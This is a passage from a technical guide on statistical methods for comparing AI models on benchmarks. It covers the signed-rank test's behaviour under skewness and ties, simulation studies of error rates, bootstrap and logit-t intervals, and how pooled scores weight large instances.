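Averaging the two differences in every pair of instances, including each instance paired with itself, gives n(n + 1)/2 values called Walsh averages. If there are no ties, W⁺ is the number of Walsh averages that are positive. This is because a positive difference with rank r produces r positive averages, one with itself and one with each of the r − 1 differences that are smaller in absolute value.

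The share of positive Walsh averages therefore estimates the probability that two randomly chosen differences have a positive sum, P(D₁ + D₂ > 0). As the benchmark grows, the probability that the signed-rank test rejects approaches 1 whenever P(D₁ + D₂ > 0) differs from one half. In the example the share is 66/78, or 85%, because the twelve averages that involve the loss are negative and all the others are positive.

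The median of the Walsh averages is the Hodges–Lehmann estimate of the pseudomedian. Here the estimate is 0.055, the same as the ordinary median. The University of Minnesota's course notes also explain how to get a confidence interval by sorting the Walsh averages and counting in the same number of places from each end. With 12 instances, taking the 14th value from each end gives a 95.75% confidence interval from 0.015 to 0.08. This interval excludes both zero and the observed mean of −0.02.

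Urbano, like 11 of the 25 textbooks, describes the signed-rank test as a test of the median, which is only true for symmetric differences. Suppose A loses by 0.01 on half of all instances and wins by 0.20 on the other half. Neither model wins more often, so the sign test has no difference to detect. But two random differences have a positive sum 75% of the time, so the signed-rank test will favour A on any large benchmark. Strictly, the signed-rank test isn't a test of the pseudomedian either, because when the differences are asymmetric but the pseudomedian is zero, the variance formula above is wrong and the error rate can settle somewhat above or below 5%.

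The usual effect size is the rank-biserial correlation,

(W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

which is 54/78 = 0.69 for the twelve instances. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently the ranks favour one model. It gives no idea of how many points are at stake, because a model that wins every instance by 0.001 gets the maximum of 1. The Hodges–Lehmann estimate is in score units and is usually more useful.

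The University of Minnesota's notes compare the three kinds of procedure by their breakdown point, the share of the data that must be corrupted before an estimate can take any value. It is zero for the t procedures, 0.293 for the signed-rank procedures and 0.5 for the sign procedures. In the twelve-instance example, A could lose by 0.90 on three instances instead of one and the pseudomedian would still be positive, although the mean would be around −0.18. This resistance to extreme values is an advantage if the extreme scores come from a broken grader, but it hides them if they are failures that would harm users.

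### Efficiency for symmetric differences

The best argument for the signed-rank test is its power. If its efficiency relative to the t-test is 1.5, the t-test needs 150 instances to match its power on 100. For a small shift in a symmetric distribution with density f and standard deviation σ, the large-sample value is

efficiency = 12σ² · (∫ f(x)² dx)²

The table gives this value for three distributions, along with the corresponding value for the sign test. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and longer tails than the normal.

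| Distribution of differences | Signed-rank against t | Sign against t |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Normal | 0.955 | 0.64 |
| Laplace | 1.50 | 2.00 |

For normal data, the signed-rank test's asymptotic efficiency relative to the t-test is exactly 3/π, which *Bayesian Rank-Based Hypothesis Testing for the Rank Sum Test* (2017) also gives. The signed-rank test is also 1.5 times as efficient as the sign test for normal data. The paper states that this second ratio holds for all distributions, but when the differences follow a Laplace distribution, the sign test needs a quarter fewer instances than the signed-rank test.

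Hodges and Lehmann proved in 1956 that the signed-rank test's efficiency relative to the t-test never falls below 0.864 and has no upper limit. In the worst case, the signed-rank test needs about 16% more instances than the t-test, and with heavy tails it can need far fewer. Extreme differences inflate the standard deviation in the t-test's denominator, but their ranks can't exceed the number of instances. Paired differences between similar models often have a sharp peak at zero and long tails on both sides. The signed-rank test is a good choice if those tails are equally long.

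None of this applies to skewed differences, because the calculation shifts a symmetric distribution by a constant. Such a shift moves the mean, median and pseudomedian by the same amount, so both tests test for the same change. With skewed differences, the pseudomedian can be positive when the mean is zero or negative. Some of the rejections counted as the signed-rank test's power would then occur when the two means are equal.

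A constant shift also describes most improvements poorly. A model that already scores 1 on many instances can't score higher on them, and a new version often improves only on certain kinds of task. Rosenblatt and Benjamini (2013), in *Another argument in favour of Wilcoxon's signed rank test*, consider changes that affect only part of the population, and find that the signed-rank test may lose less power than researchers expect or even be more powerful than the t-test.

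The better test depends on the size of the gains. Suppose the differences are normal noise with standard deviation σ, except on a small share of instances where A gains a fixed amount instead. By the same kind of efficiency calculation, the signed-rank test needs fewer instances if that amount is below about 1.5σ, and the t-test needs fewer if it is above. The t-test is therefore better at detecting the rare large gains that often determine which model scores higher on a benchmark.

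### Zeros and ties

The test was designed for continuous measurements, where two differences are never exactly equal. Benchmark scores often produce equal differences. Two strong models both score 1 on many instances, which gives differences of zero, and a grader that checks five facts can only give scores in steps of 0.2.

Wilcoxon's rule, still the default in most software, drops zero differences. If the two models tie on a thirteenth instance, p therefore stays at 0.034. If A instead loses that instance by 0.005, p falls to 0.027, so a slight loss strengthens the case for A. Pratt described this kind of paradox in 1959 and proposed ranking the zeros with the other differences, then leaving their ranks out of both sums. Under Pratt's rule, p is 0.021 if A wins the thirteenth instance by 0.005, 0.024 if the models tie and 0.027 if A loses by 0.005, so p rises as A does worse, as one would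 expect.

When there are many zeros, Pratt's rule also makes the nonzero differences' ranks more nearly equal, because the zeros take the lowest ranks and raise every other rank by the number of zeros. With ten tied instances added to the original twelve, A's gains have ranks 11 to 21 and the loss has rank 22, so p is 0.006, the same as in the sign test. Wilcoxon's rule still gives 0.034.

Conover compared the two rules in *On methods of handling ties in the Wilcoxon signed-rank test* (1973) and found that each is more efficient in some situations. The University of Minnesota's notes describe dropping zeros as acceptable for this test, but say that ignoring data that favour the null hypothesis "still seems like cheating". Evaluators with many zero differences should at least report which rule they used, since the choice can change whether p falls below 0.05.

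Equal non-zero differences share the average of the ranks they would otherwise occupy, which changes the null distribution slightly. In one of the University of Minnesota's examples, with 12 differences, tables that ignore the ties give a one-sided p of 0.039, whereas going through all 4,096 sign patterns gives 0.033. Floating-point arithmetic can also break ties. For example, it gives slightly different results for 0.3 − 0.2 and 0.2 − 0.1, so the evaluator should round the differences before ranking them.

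### Right-or-wrong scores

With right-or-wrong scores, every non-zero difference is 1 or −1, so all of them tie and share the same rank. The signed-rank test then only counts wins, like the sign test. If A alone is right on b instances and B alone on c, the tie-corrected statistic is

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The square of z is the statistic of McNemar's test, the standard test for paired right-or-wrong answers. The uncorrected variance formula from the start of this section would make z about 13% too small.

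The objection about symmetry does not apply here. Differences of 1 and −1 are equally likely exactly when the models have equal accuracy, so equal accuracy and symmetry are the same hypothesis.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), which tests models on obscure programming languages, runs a signed-rank test on whether each problem was solved with and without three worked examples in the prompt, and reports p = 0.505. On solved-or-not outcomes, this is equivalent to McNemar's test, and nearly all the paired differences are zero. Across five models and five languages, the models solved 26 of 2,000 problems without the examples and 31 with them. If the test pools all these results, at most 57 pairs have a non-zero difference, and only those affect the p-value. A non-significant result from so few pairs is weak evidence that the examples don't help.

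McNemar's test with the normal or chi-squared approximation is unreliable when b + c is small, and the exact version, which is the sign test, is safer. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark on writing software tests, compares 14 models with the chi-squared version. Its pass rates for Rust are below 10%, so the exact version would be better for any two models whose results differ on only a few tasks.

### Changing the scale of the scores

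The signed-rank test requires scores whose spacing is meaningful, because it subtracts paired scores before ranking the differences. The sign test requires only that their order be meaningful, which many people think is true of rank tests in general. *Multiplication-Combination Tests for Incomplete Paired Data* (2018) states that a test based on ranked differences is not a test for ordinal data.

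Suppose A scores 0.99 to B's 0.96 on eight instances and 0.50 to B's 0.60 on three. On the original scale, the three losses of 0.10 have the highest ranks, so W⁺ is 36, W⁻ is 30 and p is 0.83. The scores can also be converted to log-odds, ln(score / (1 − score)), a common scale for probabilities. A still wins the same eight instances and loses the same three, but each gain becomes 1.42 and each loss 0.41. The losses now have the lowest ranks, so W⁻ is 6 and p is 0.008.

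The signed-rank test requires an evaluator to decide whether a step from 0.96 to 0.99 is larger than one from 0.50 to 0.60, so it doesn't help an evaluator who chose it because a model-graded score has no reliable spacing. The t-test also depends on the scale, but evaluators who report a mean have already committed to a scale.

### Reporting a bootstrap interval and a signed-rank test together

Many papers report both a bootstrap interval for the mean difference and a signed-rank p-value. If both favour A, A has the higher average and its lead doesn't come only from a few large wins. Together, they support a stronger description of the result than either does alone. But both come from the same instances, so they aren't independent evidence, and if the sample happens to suit A, both will be wrong. For normally distributed differences on a large benchmark, the t and signed-rank statistics have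 a correlation of 0.98, so the signed-rank test adds almost no evidence beyond the t-test.

When the two procedures clearly disagree, it is usually because the differences are skewed and the procedures estimate different things. There are two typical cases.

| Case | Mean difference and 95% t interval | Signed-rank p |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve instances | −0.02 (−0.20 to 0.16) | 0.034 |
| 100 instances, ten large wins for A | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) | 0.10 |

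In the second row, the models differ by at most 0.02 on 90 instances, equally in both directions, and A wins the other ten by 0.50. The ten wins have the highest ranks, but with the other 90 differences split evenly, they aren't enough to make the result significant. A does score higher on average, which a user would notice over many tasks but most likely not on a single one.

Both results in such a pair are valid, but picking the one with the smaller p-value raises the error rate. The evaluator should use the test that matches the estimand chosen in advance. Reporting the Hodges–Lehmann estimate next to the mean helps show why the tests disagree. For the twelve instances, these are 0.055 and −0.02. If the two estimates are close, the tests more likely disagree because one has more power for that shape of distribution, or because one p-value is just above 0.05 and the other just below.

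In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, the signed-rank test may have picked up some asymmetry in the score differences that has little effect on the averages. The paper reports signed-rank p-values of 0.12 and 0.29 for two pairs of neighbouring models whose means differ by 0.001 and 0.005, apparently in that order, and both bootstrap intervals include zero. Without the correction for testing several pairs, the 0.12 would have been about 0.06. If the models' scores correlate at 0.9, a mean difference of 0.001 on the paper's 3,023 dilemmas is only about half a standard error, and a test of the mean would give a p-value of about 0.6.

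*XREPOTEST* reports a bootstrap interval for each model's pass rate, so two models' intervals can overlap even where McNemar's test finds a significant difference. An interval for the paired difference would remove this apparent conflict. *evalci* reports such an interval, and its sign-flip and bootstrap-shift tests also concern the mean, so the interval and the tests rarely disagree.

Saha Roy, Wallace and Aslam (2024), in *Don't Pay Attention, PLANT It*, mark a gain as significant only if the signed-rank test gives p < 0.05 and the bootstrap interval excludes zero. This strict rule would leave the ten large wins in the table unmarked. For metrics without per-instance scores, they describe running the signed-rank test on pairs of scores from bootstrap resamples. They warn that the resamples are not strictly independent, and they give priority to the bootstrap interval.

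With enough resamples, the signed-rank test will reject zero for almost any observed gap, because the resampled differences centre on that gap. This problem is more basic than the lack of independence. If the gap is 0.3 standard errors, an ordinary test gives p = 0.76, but a signed-rank test on 1,000 resamples gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, because its sample size is the number of resamples rather than the number of instances. Under the joint rule, the bootstrap interval alone therefore decides the result for these metrics, and the signed-rank test can be left out.

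## How often each procedure errs in simulations

To measure a test's Type I error rate, researchers need comparisons in which the null hypothesis is known to be true. Nobody knows the true mean scores of two real systems, so researchers choose the true means themselves, generate thousands of artificial benchmarks and count how often each test rejects the null hypothesis.

Most of this evidence comes from information retrieval, the study of search engines. A retrieval experiment closely resembles an AI benchmark because every system answers the same queries, typically about 50, and gets a score between 0 and 1 on each. The scores are usually skewed, and researchers compare systems by their paired differences. Most of the systems in these studies are search engines from the 1990s and early 2010s, but the findings about statistical procedures apply to an AI benchmark to the extent that its paired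 differences have a similar shape.

Before these simulations, researchers often split a real set of queries in half, ran the same test on each half and counted how often the two conclusions disagreed. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since a test can lead to the same wrong conclusion on both halves.

### New queries for the same systems

Urbano, Lima and Hanjalic (2019), in *Statistical Significance Testing in Information Retrieval*, based their simulation on results from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared evaluations. To measure Type I errors, they repeated four steps:

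1. Pick two real systems at random and fit a distribution to each one's per-query scores.
2. Fit a copula, a function that describes how the two systems' scores depend on each other, separately from how each is distributed.
3. Give both simulated systems the first system's score distribution, so that their true means are equal.
4. Draw scores for 25, 50 or 100 new queries and run five significance tests.

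They did this for five retrieval measures, three of which matter below. Average precision (AP) is higher when relevant documents are ranked near the top, P@10 is the share of the first ten results that are relevant, and reciprocal rank (RR) is one divided by the position of the first relevant result. Including the simulations of power, the study produced over 500 million p-values.

With 50 queries, the t-test and the sign-flip permutation test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis at the intended rates, 5% of the time at the 5% level and 1% at the 1% level. The bootstrap-shift test did so 5.9% and 1.4% of the time. Its lack of a small-sample correction would explain almost all of the excess. For 50 normally distributed differences, a test that uses the normal multiplier and a standard error shrunk by √(49/50) has error rates of 5.8% and 1.4%. Skewness therefore probably adds little to the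 two-sided error rate, and a correction like the t-test's would remove most of the excess. Urbano and colleagues recommend abandoning the bootstrap-shift test because the t-test is simpler and more accurate for means.

The signed-rank test rejected too often on AP, and its excess errors grew as the number of queries rose from 25 to 100, while the bootstrap's excess errors shrank. The signed-rank test did better on P@10, where the paired differences are nearly symmetric, but it still made too many errors with large samples.

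To measure power, the researchers shifted one system's distribution so that its true mean was 0.01 to 0.10 higher. The sign test clearly had the least power, and the other four tests were similar. Of these, the bootstrap-shift test usually had slightly more power than the rest, while the signed-rank test had slightly more than the t-test on AP and slightly less on P@10. These small differences are not a good reason to prefer one test over another, because a test that rejects too many true null hypotheses will also tend to reject more false ones.

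In the same data, some significant results favoured the worse system. With 50 queries and a true difference of 0.01 in AP, the t-test was significant in 9.5% of comparisons, and in 0.7% of all comparisons it was significant in favour of the worse system. About one significant result in 14 was therefore wrong about which system was better, even though rejecting the null hypothesis was correct. The proportion was almost the same for P@10. The signed-rank and sign tests made more of these errors than the t-test. With more queries, the t-test made them less often, but the other two tests became even less reliable.

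### New runs on the same queries

Parapar, Losada and colleagues (2020) reached the opposite conclusion in *Using Score Distributions to Compare Statistical Significance Tests for Information Retrieval Evaluation*. They also used TREC results, but they simulated the search engine's output rather than its final scores.

A search engine scores how well each document matches the query, then sorts the documents by score. For each system and query, Parapar and colleagues fitted one distribution to the match scores of relevant documents and another to those of irrelevant documents. They drew 1,000 match scores from this model, sorted them into an artificial ranking, and computed its AP. To make the null hypothesis true, they drew two rankings from the same model for each of 50 queries and tested the 50 paired differences in AP. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of 268 system runs.

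The signed-rank and permutation tests had error rates close to 5%. The t-test, the sign test and the bootstrap had lower rates, especially with few queries. Parapar and colleagues then improved one system by raising the average match number of its relevant documents by up to 30%. The signed-rank and sign tests detected the improvement more often than the other three. Parapar and colleagues concluded that retrieval researchers should use one of these two tests.

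In *Testing the tests*, Parapar, Losada and Barreiro (2021) repeated the comparison with a different model of rankings and again found that the signed-rank test was the most reliable.

The t-test's error rate is probably low in these simulations because AP changes a lot from one random ranking to the next on some queries and hardly at all on others. The 50 differences then have a symmetric distribution with long tails, which makes the t-test reject too rarely and gives it less power than the rank-based tests. The sign test's error rate is low because, with 50 untied queries, its possible error rates jump from 3.3% to 6.5%, and a test at the 5% level has to use the lower one.

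### Two null hypotheses

The two groups simulated different null hypotheses. For Urbano and colleagues, the null hypothesis is that two systems have the same mean score over a population of queries:

E[A − B] = 0

For Parapar and colleagues, it is that two outputs come from the same system, so that on every query q

A and B have the same distribution, given q

In the second case, the two scores on a query are exchangeable, so the differences are symmetric about zero, as the signed-rank test assumes. The 5% error rates of the signed-rank and permutation tests follow from this design and would have been the same for any search engine and any set of queries. The simulation therefore couldn't show how the signed-rank test performs when its assumption fails.

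An evaluator who compares two different models by their mean scores needs the first null hypothesis, because the models can have equal means even when the differences between their scores are asymmetric. The second null hypothesis suits a narrower question, such as whether an update changed a model's behaviour at all.

Parapar and colleagues' null hypothesis is also narrow for evaluators who care only about a fixed set of queries. It excludes pairs of systems that have the same average over, say, 50 queries although each system is better on half of them.

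The results on power are more useful. The simulations improved the system in the same way on every query, which raised scores on most queries but, by chance, lowered them on a few. When an improvement is that consistent in direction but varies in size, a test based on ranks or signs can detect it with fewer instances than the t-test needs.

### How skewness accounts for the conflict

In 2021, Parapar and colleagues offered another explanation for the disagreement, arguing that simulating scores from standard families of distributions favours tests that make similar assumptions, such as the t-test. In *How do Metric Score Distributions affect the Type I Error Rate*, Urbano, Corsi and Hanjalic (2021) checked this by reanalysing 125 million p-values from the 2019 study, using a linear model to separate the effects of the score distribution, the copula and the number of queries.

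The t-test's error rate stayed close to 5% for every score distribution. Many of the distributions were also smoothed versions of the data rather than standard families. The objection therefore doesn't explain the results.

The copula mattered much more. With a symmetric copula and equal score distributions, the two simulated systems are exchangeable, so the signed-rank test's assumption holds. The Tawn copula, the only asymmetric one among the 11 families available in the simulation, can give skewed differences even when the means are equal. In one example, the same distribution of AP scores gave differences with a skewness of almost exactly zero under a symmetric copula and −2.66 under a Tawn copula.

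On AP, the signed-rank test's estimated error rate was 15.2% with the Tawn copula and about 5% with the others. The simulation chose the Tawn copula 22% of the time, which gives an overall error rate of about 7%. That average makes the test look mildly flawed in general, when it works well except with the Tawn copula.

Urbano and colleagues also estimated error rates for eight levels of skewness, from below 0.25 to above 1.75. Skewness affected all the tests to some extent, but the signed-rank test was the least robust. The table shows roughly how high the plotted error rates and their confidence intervals reach across all eight levels.

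| Measure | t-test | Bootstrap-shift | Signed-rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 6% | 7% | 26% |
| P@10 | 9% | 9% | 12% |
| RR | 7% | 9% | 11% |

Skewness can also affect the t-test, as the figure for P@10 shows. These error rates are also two-sided, so they can stay near 5% even when most of the errors favour one model.

When paired differences are skewed, the signed-rank test can reject more often as the sample grows, even if their mean is zero. Suppose the differences follow a shifted gamma distribution, a standard family of skewed distributions, with mean zero and skewness γ. The probability that two random differences have a positive sum is then about 0.5 − 0.047γ. The test detects any departure of this probability from 0.5, so its z-score shifts by about 0.08γ√n on average.

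| Skewness | 50 instances | 100 instances | 1,000 instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 7% | 25% |
| 1 | 9% | 13% | 73% |
| 2 | 22% | 38% | over 99% |

These are the signed-rank test's error rates when it is used to test for equal means. At a skewness of 2, the rates for 25, 50 and 100 instances average about 25%, close to the highest rates that Urbano and colleagues plotted for AP. The exact rates depend on the shape of the distribution, but their growth with the number of instances does not.

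Urbano and colleagues acknowledge that most of the simulated pairs in the 2019 simulation had no skewness, even when the real pair's differences were skewed, because the program usually chose a symmetric copula. This gave the signed-rank test an advantage, yet it still did worse than the t-test. But some of the skewness that the Tawn copula reproduced may have been sampling noise, since there were only 50 queries. Even if the true distribution is normal, the skewness of a sample of 50 has a standard error of about 0.35. The simulations are therefore better evidence of how the tests respond to skewness than of how common skewness is.

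### Thousands of instances

In *Inference at Scale*, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand (2023) applied the same simulation method to much larger samples, from 25 to 20,000 instances. They used 63 systems that rank passages for web searches and 58 versions of recommender systems on each of three datasets. In the recommender data, each user counts as an instance. For each dataset and sample size, they simulated 10,000 comparisons between systems with equal means.

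As sample size grew, the signed-rank test's error rate rose from close to the nominal level to above it, while the bootstrap-shift test's fell from above the nominal level to close to it. The t-test and the permutation test stayed close to the nominal level at every size. The sign test made too few errors with small samples and too many with large ones. These results are for reciprocal rank. The signed-rank and sign tests exceeded the nominal level by much more on nDCG, a measure that gives more credit to relevant items higher in the list.

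Ihemelandu and Ekstrand explain that no real distribution of differences is perfectly symmetric, and that a large sample makes even slight asymmetry statistically significant. By the calculation above, a skewness of only 0.1, too small to notice in a histogram, would give the signed-rank test an error rate of about 21% with 20,000 instances.

The signed-rank test also has no clear power advantage at this scale, though power is the usual argument for using it. With 50 instances, the signed-rank and sign tests were the most powerful on reciprocal rank, and the t-test was the least. With thousands, all the tests had about the same power and detected even very small differences almost every time. For example, if the per-instance differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, a true mean difference of 0.01 is 4.7 standard errors from zero with 20,000 instances. Ihemelandu and Ekstrand advise against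 the signed-rank and sign tests for experiments this large, and recommend judging a result by the size of the difference as well as its p-value.

### Bootstrap intervals for 15 to 100 instances

Many AI evaluations are much smaller than this. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested intervals and p-values on simulated benchmarks of 15 to 100 instances to choose the default methods for the evalstats package. The graded scores came from 14 distributions between 0 and 1, including strongly skewed ones and some in which 70% of scores were exactly 0 or exactly 1. Arawjo varied the reliability of the scores and the true difference between the models, and simulated 300 benchmarks for each combination. The table gives the coverage of nominal 95% intervals for the mean paired difference.

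| Interval | 15 instances | 30 instances | 100 instances | Lowest in any scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 91.7% | 93.5% | 94.5% | 82.3% |
| BCa bootstrap | 91.1% | 93.2% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Studentised bootstrap | 94.2% | 94.7% | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| Smoothed bootstrap | 95.3% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 87.0% |
| Student's t | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 86.7% |
| Logit-t | 95.1% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 86.7% |

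Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 instances. For paired graded scores, the percentile interval's coverage is again too low mostly because it lacks the small-sample correction. With normally distributed differences, its coverage would be 92.0%, 93.6% and 94.6% at these three sizes, almost the same as in the table. The expanded percentile interval that Hesterberg describes should therefore fix most of the problem, but Arawjo didn't test it. With 100 instances, the ordinary percentile interval's coverage is only half a percentage point too low.

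BCa does no better than the percentile interval here, probably because its correction for skewness doesn't help much when the paired differences are roughly symmetric. The smoothed bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to each resampled value, instead gives intervals that are slightly too wide.

Bootstrap intervals do worse on right-or-wrong scores. On artificial data, the percentile interval's coverage averaged 63% with 15 instances and 89% with 100, and BCa's averaged 55% and 86%. These averages include many extreme scenarios in which only one model ever wins. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and treated the mean on the full benchmark as the true value. In these samples, the percentile interval covered the true difference 83% of the time with 15 instances and 95.5% with 100. The paper's statement that no bootstrap interval reached 95% on paired right-or-wrong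 scores at 100 instances is therefore true only of the artificial data.

In a smaller example with similar results, Arawjo ran eight prompts on 120 customer-support tickets, then repeatedly drew 20 tickets and compared the prompts in pairs. The percentile interval contained the difference on the full set in 88% of cases, and the BCa interval did in 82%. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary win for each model before calculating the standard error. It covered the true difference at least 91% of the time in every artificial scenario and did better in the worst cases than the Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend.

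### The logit-t interval

For graded scores, Arawjo recommends the logit-t interval. This is a t interval calculated on the log-odds of the mean and then converted back, so its limits can't go beyond the possible range. For a mean score m with standard error SE, the usual version is

ln(m / (1 − m)) ± t\* · SE / (m(1 − m))

If all the scores are identical, evalstats switches to an exact interval for counts of right and wrong answers, so the interval never has zero width.

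The logit-t interval has clearly better coverage for a single model's mean score. With 15 instances, it covered the true mean 95.4% of the time, compared with 87.9% for the t interval and 86.2% for the percentile bootstrap. In the worst scenario, its coverage was 90% and the t interval's was 38%. For means near 0 or 1, the log-odds scale stretches the interval towards the middle of the range, where the true mean is more likely to be if the sample has missed some rare scores.

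For the difference between two models, the logit-t interval is almost the same as the t interval. The logit-t calculation first rescales the paired differences to run from 0 to 1, so a difference of zero becomes 0.5, where the log-odds curve is almost straight. On the twelve instances, the logit-t interval runs from −0.19 to 0.16 and the t interval from −0.20 to 0.16. In Arawjo's simulations, the two intervals had nearly identical coverage, and the logit-t interval was about 1% narrower. The logit-t interval had a greater advantage on ratings from 1 to 5, where its lowest coverage in any scenario was 89%, compared with 74% for the t interval.

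An earlier release of evalstats used the smoothed bootstrap by default for graded scores, and its documentation described p-values from bootstrap intervals as more robust than those from the signed-rank test. The 2026 paper replaced both defaults.

### Why evalstats uses the signed-rank test

Arawjo now recommends the signed-rank test for p-values on graded scores. The table gives error rates on simulated data and power on both simulated and real data.

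| Test | Type I error | Power, simulated scores | Power, real benchmark results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed-rank | 4.8% | 53.7% | 69.6% |
| Paired t | 4.9% | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| Sign-flip permutation | 4.8% | 54.1% | 72.4% |
| Bootstrap | 6.6% | 58.1% | 75.4% |

The signed-rank test and the t-test perform almost equally well on simulated data, and the t-test has slightly more power on real results. Each had an error rate of 9.7% in its worst scenario. This isn't good evidence of a problem with either test, because chance alone would produce a maximum of about 9% across several hundred scenarios with 300 simulated benchmarks each.

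Arawjo gives three reasons for preferring the signed-rank test: it is slightly more conservative on small samples, it makes no parametric assumptions, and researchers in many fields know it. The first advantage is tiny, since the error rates with 20 instances were 4.8% and 4.9%. The second doesn't make the test valid for comparing means, because that also requires the paired differences to be symmetrically distributed.

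The way Arawjo constructed the null hypothesis kept the simulations from revealing a failure of symmetry. For the real benchmark results, Arawjo randomly swapped the two models' scores on each instance, which makes the scores exchangeable, as in Parapar and colleagues' simulations. For the artificial data, the null hypothesis was a true difference of zero between two models with the same score distribution and reliability. Those scores are very likely exchangeable too, because nothing in the description makes the two models depend on each other asymmetrically.

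The simulations therefore show that the signed-rank test works only for the case where two models are interchangeable. When two different models have equal means but skewed differences, the earlier calculation gives the test an error rate of 13% for 100 instances and a skewness of 1. The t-test's error rate comes from the same simulations, but the retrieval studies also support using it when differences aren't symmetric.

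The recommendation can also produce reports in which the confidence interval and the p-value disagree. For right-or-wrong scores, Arawjo decided against the signed-rank test partly because it disagreed with the recommended confidence interval about three times as often as McNemar's test did. For graded scores, evalstats reports a logit-t interval for the mean beside a signed-rank p-value, and the two can disagree in the same way.

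### Error rates by procedure

The table below gives two-sided error rates at a nominal level of 5%. An interval's error rate is the share of simulated benchmarks in which it missed the true value. Where there are two figures, they are for the smaller and larger number of instances, in that order.

| Procedure | Estimand or hypothesis | Instances | Skewness of differences | Error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
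| Paired t-test | Mean | 50 | Mostly zero, sometimes strong | 5.0% | Urbano and colleagues, 2019 |
| Paired t-test | Mean | 25–100 | From near 0 to above 1.75 | Up to about 6% on AP, 9% on P@10 | Urbano and colleagues, 2021 |
| Sign-flip permutation test | Mean | 50 | Mostly zero, sometimes strong | 5.0% | Urbano and colleagues, 2019 |
| Bootstrap-shift test | Mean | 50 | Mostly zero, sometimes strong | 5.9% | Urbano and colleagues, 2019 |
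| Percentile interval | Mean | 15 and 100 | Probably small | 8.3% and 5.5% | Arawjo |
| BCa interval | Mean | 15 and 100 | Probably small | 8.9% and 5.5% | Arawjo |
| Studentised interval | Mean | 15 and 100 | Probably small | 5.8% and 5.1% | Arawjo |
| t and logit-t intervals | Mean | 15–100 | Probably small | About 5% | Arawjo |
| Signed-rank test | Symmetry about zero | 50 | Zero by construction | About 5% | Parapar and colleagues, 2020 |
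| Signed-rank test | Symmetry, read as equal means | 25–100 | From near 0 to above 1.75 | Up to about 26% on AP | Urbano and colleagues, 2021 |
| Signed-rank test | Symmetry, read as equal means | Up to 20,000 | Slight | Above 5%, rising with n | Ihemelandu and Ekstrand |

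## Whether a few large instances decide a pooled score

The simulations in the previous section use averages that weight every instance equally. In a pooled score, larger instances count more, and one can outweigh all the others combined. An evaluator can check for this with a table listing each instance's size and each model's result on it.

### A pooled score as a weighted average

Let m be the size of an instance, such as its number of claims, and c the number of those units that a model gets right. The pooled score is

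R = Σc / Σm

If r = c/m is the model's score on one instance, this is the same as

R = Σ (m / Σm) · r

which is an average of the per-instance scores, weighted by size. The instance-averaged score r̄ gives every instance the weight 1/n instead. The gap between the two is

R − r̄ = Cov(m, r) / m̄

where m̄ is the mean size. Pooling therefore raises a model's score if the model does better on large instances than on small ones, and lowers it if the model does worse on them.

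Many metrics have this form. If an evaluator counts the errors a model finds across documents, a document with 50 errors has 50 times the weight of a document with one. In machine translation, BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and phrases also appear in a reference translation. Cavalin, Domingues and Pinhanez (2024), in *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements*, show that a simplified BLEU over a whole test set is an average of sentence scores weighted by length.

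The weights can also be hours or money. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, multiplies each task's score by the time a person needed for it and adds up the results. Dividing that sum by the total hours gives R, with m in hours. SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance programming tasks, adds up the fees a model would have earned. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), it has over 1,400 tasks worth more than $1 million in total, with single tasks worth up to $32,000. A $32,000 task has about 45 times the weight of the average one. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) asks benchmark builders who use such weights to state where the weights come from and how they are normalised.

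For classifiers, the usual pooled metric is the micro-averaged F1 score,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the total numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. *Gate AI* (2026), a security evaluation, pools these counts over several source datasets and warns that the larger sources dominate the result. The size of an instance here is its own 2TP + FP + FN, which is the number of items the model flagged plus the number it should have flagged. A model that flags more items in a document gives that document more weight, so two models can have different weights on the same instances. BLEU has the same property, because its weights are the lengths of the model's own translations.

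### Ten documents

Suppose that two models process nine documents with 20 units each and one document with 820.

| | Units | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each small document | 20 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The large document | 820 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Pooled score | 1,000 | 0.846 | 0.841 |
| Instance-averaged score | – | 0.63 | 0.805 |
| Pooled score without the large document | 180 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

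A gets 846 of the 1,000 units right and B gets 841, so A has the higher pooled score. But B does better on nine of the ten documents and has a much higher instance average. A's pooled score is 0.216 above its instance average, while B's is only 0.036 above, because A's results depend much more on document size.

### How concentrated the weights are

The simplest check is the share of the total that the largest k instances hold:

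share(k) = (sum of the k largest m) / Σm

The largest document holds 82% of the units, compared with 10% if all ten were equally long. Listing the shares held by the largest 1, 5 and 10 documents is usually enough to reveal a problem.

Some metrics concentrate weight on a few instances because of the scores those instances receive. SWE-fficiency, a benchmark of 498 tasks on speeding up code, takes the harmonic mean of its speed-up ratios, so a task with a ratio of s adds 1/s to the denominator. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that each submission's ten worst tasks account for between 58.5% and 82.8% of that denominator. For Claude Opus 4.5, one task with a ratio of 0.00134 accounts for 33.6%. Deleting that task would raise the model's score from about 0.22 to about 0.34.

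A single number can summarise the whole set of weights. If the per-instance scores are independent and have the same variance σ², the variance of R is σ² · Σm² / (Σm)². The variance of a plain mean of N scores is σ²/N. The two are equal when N is

effective number of instances = (Σm)² / Σm²

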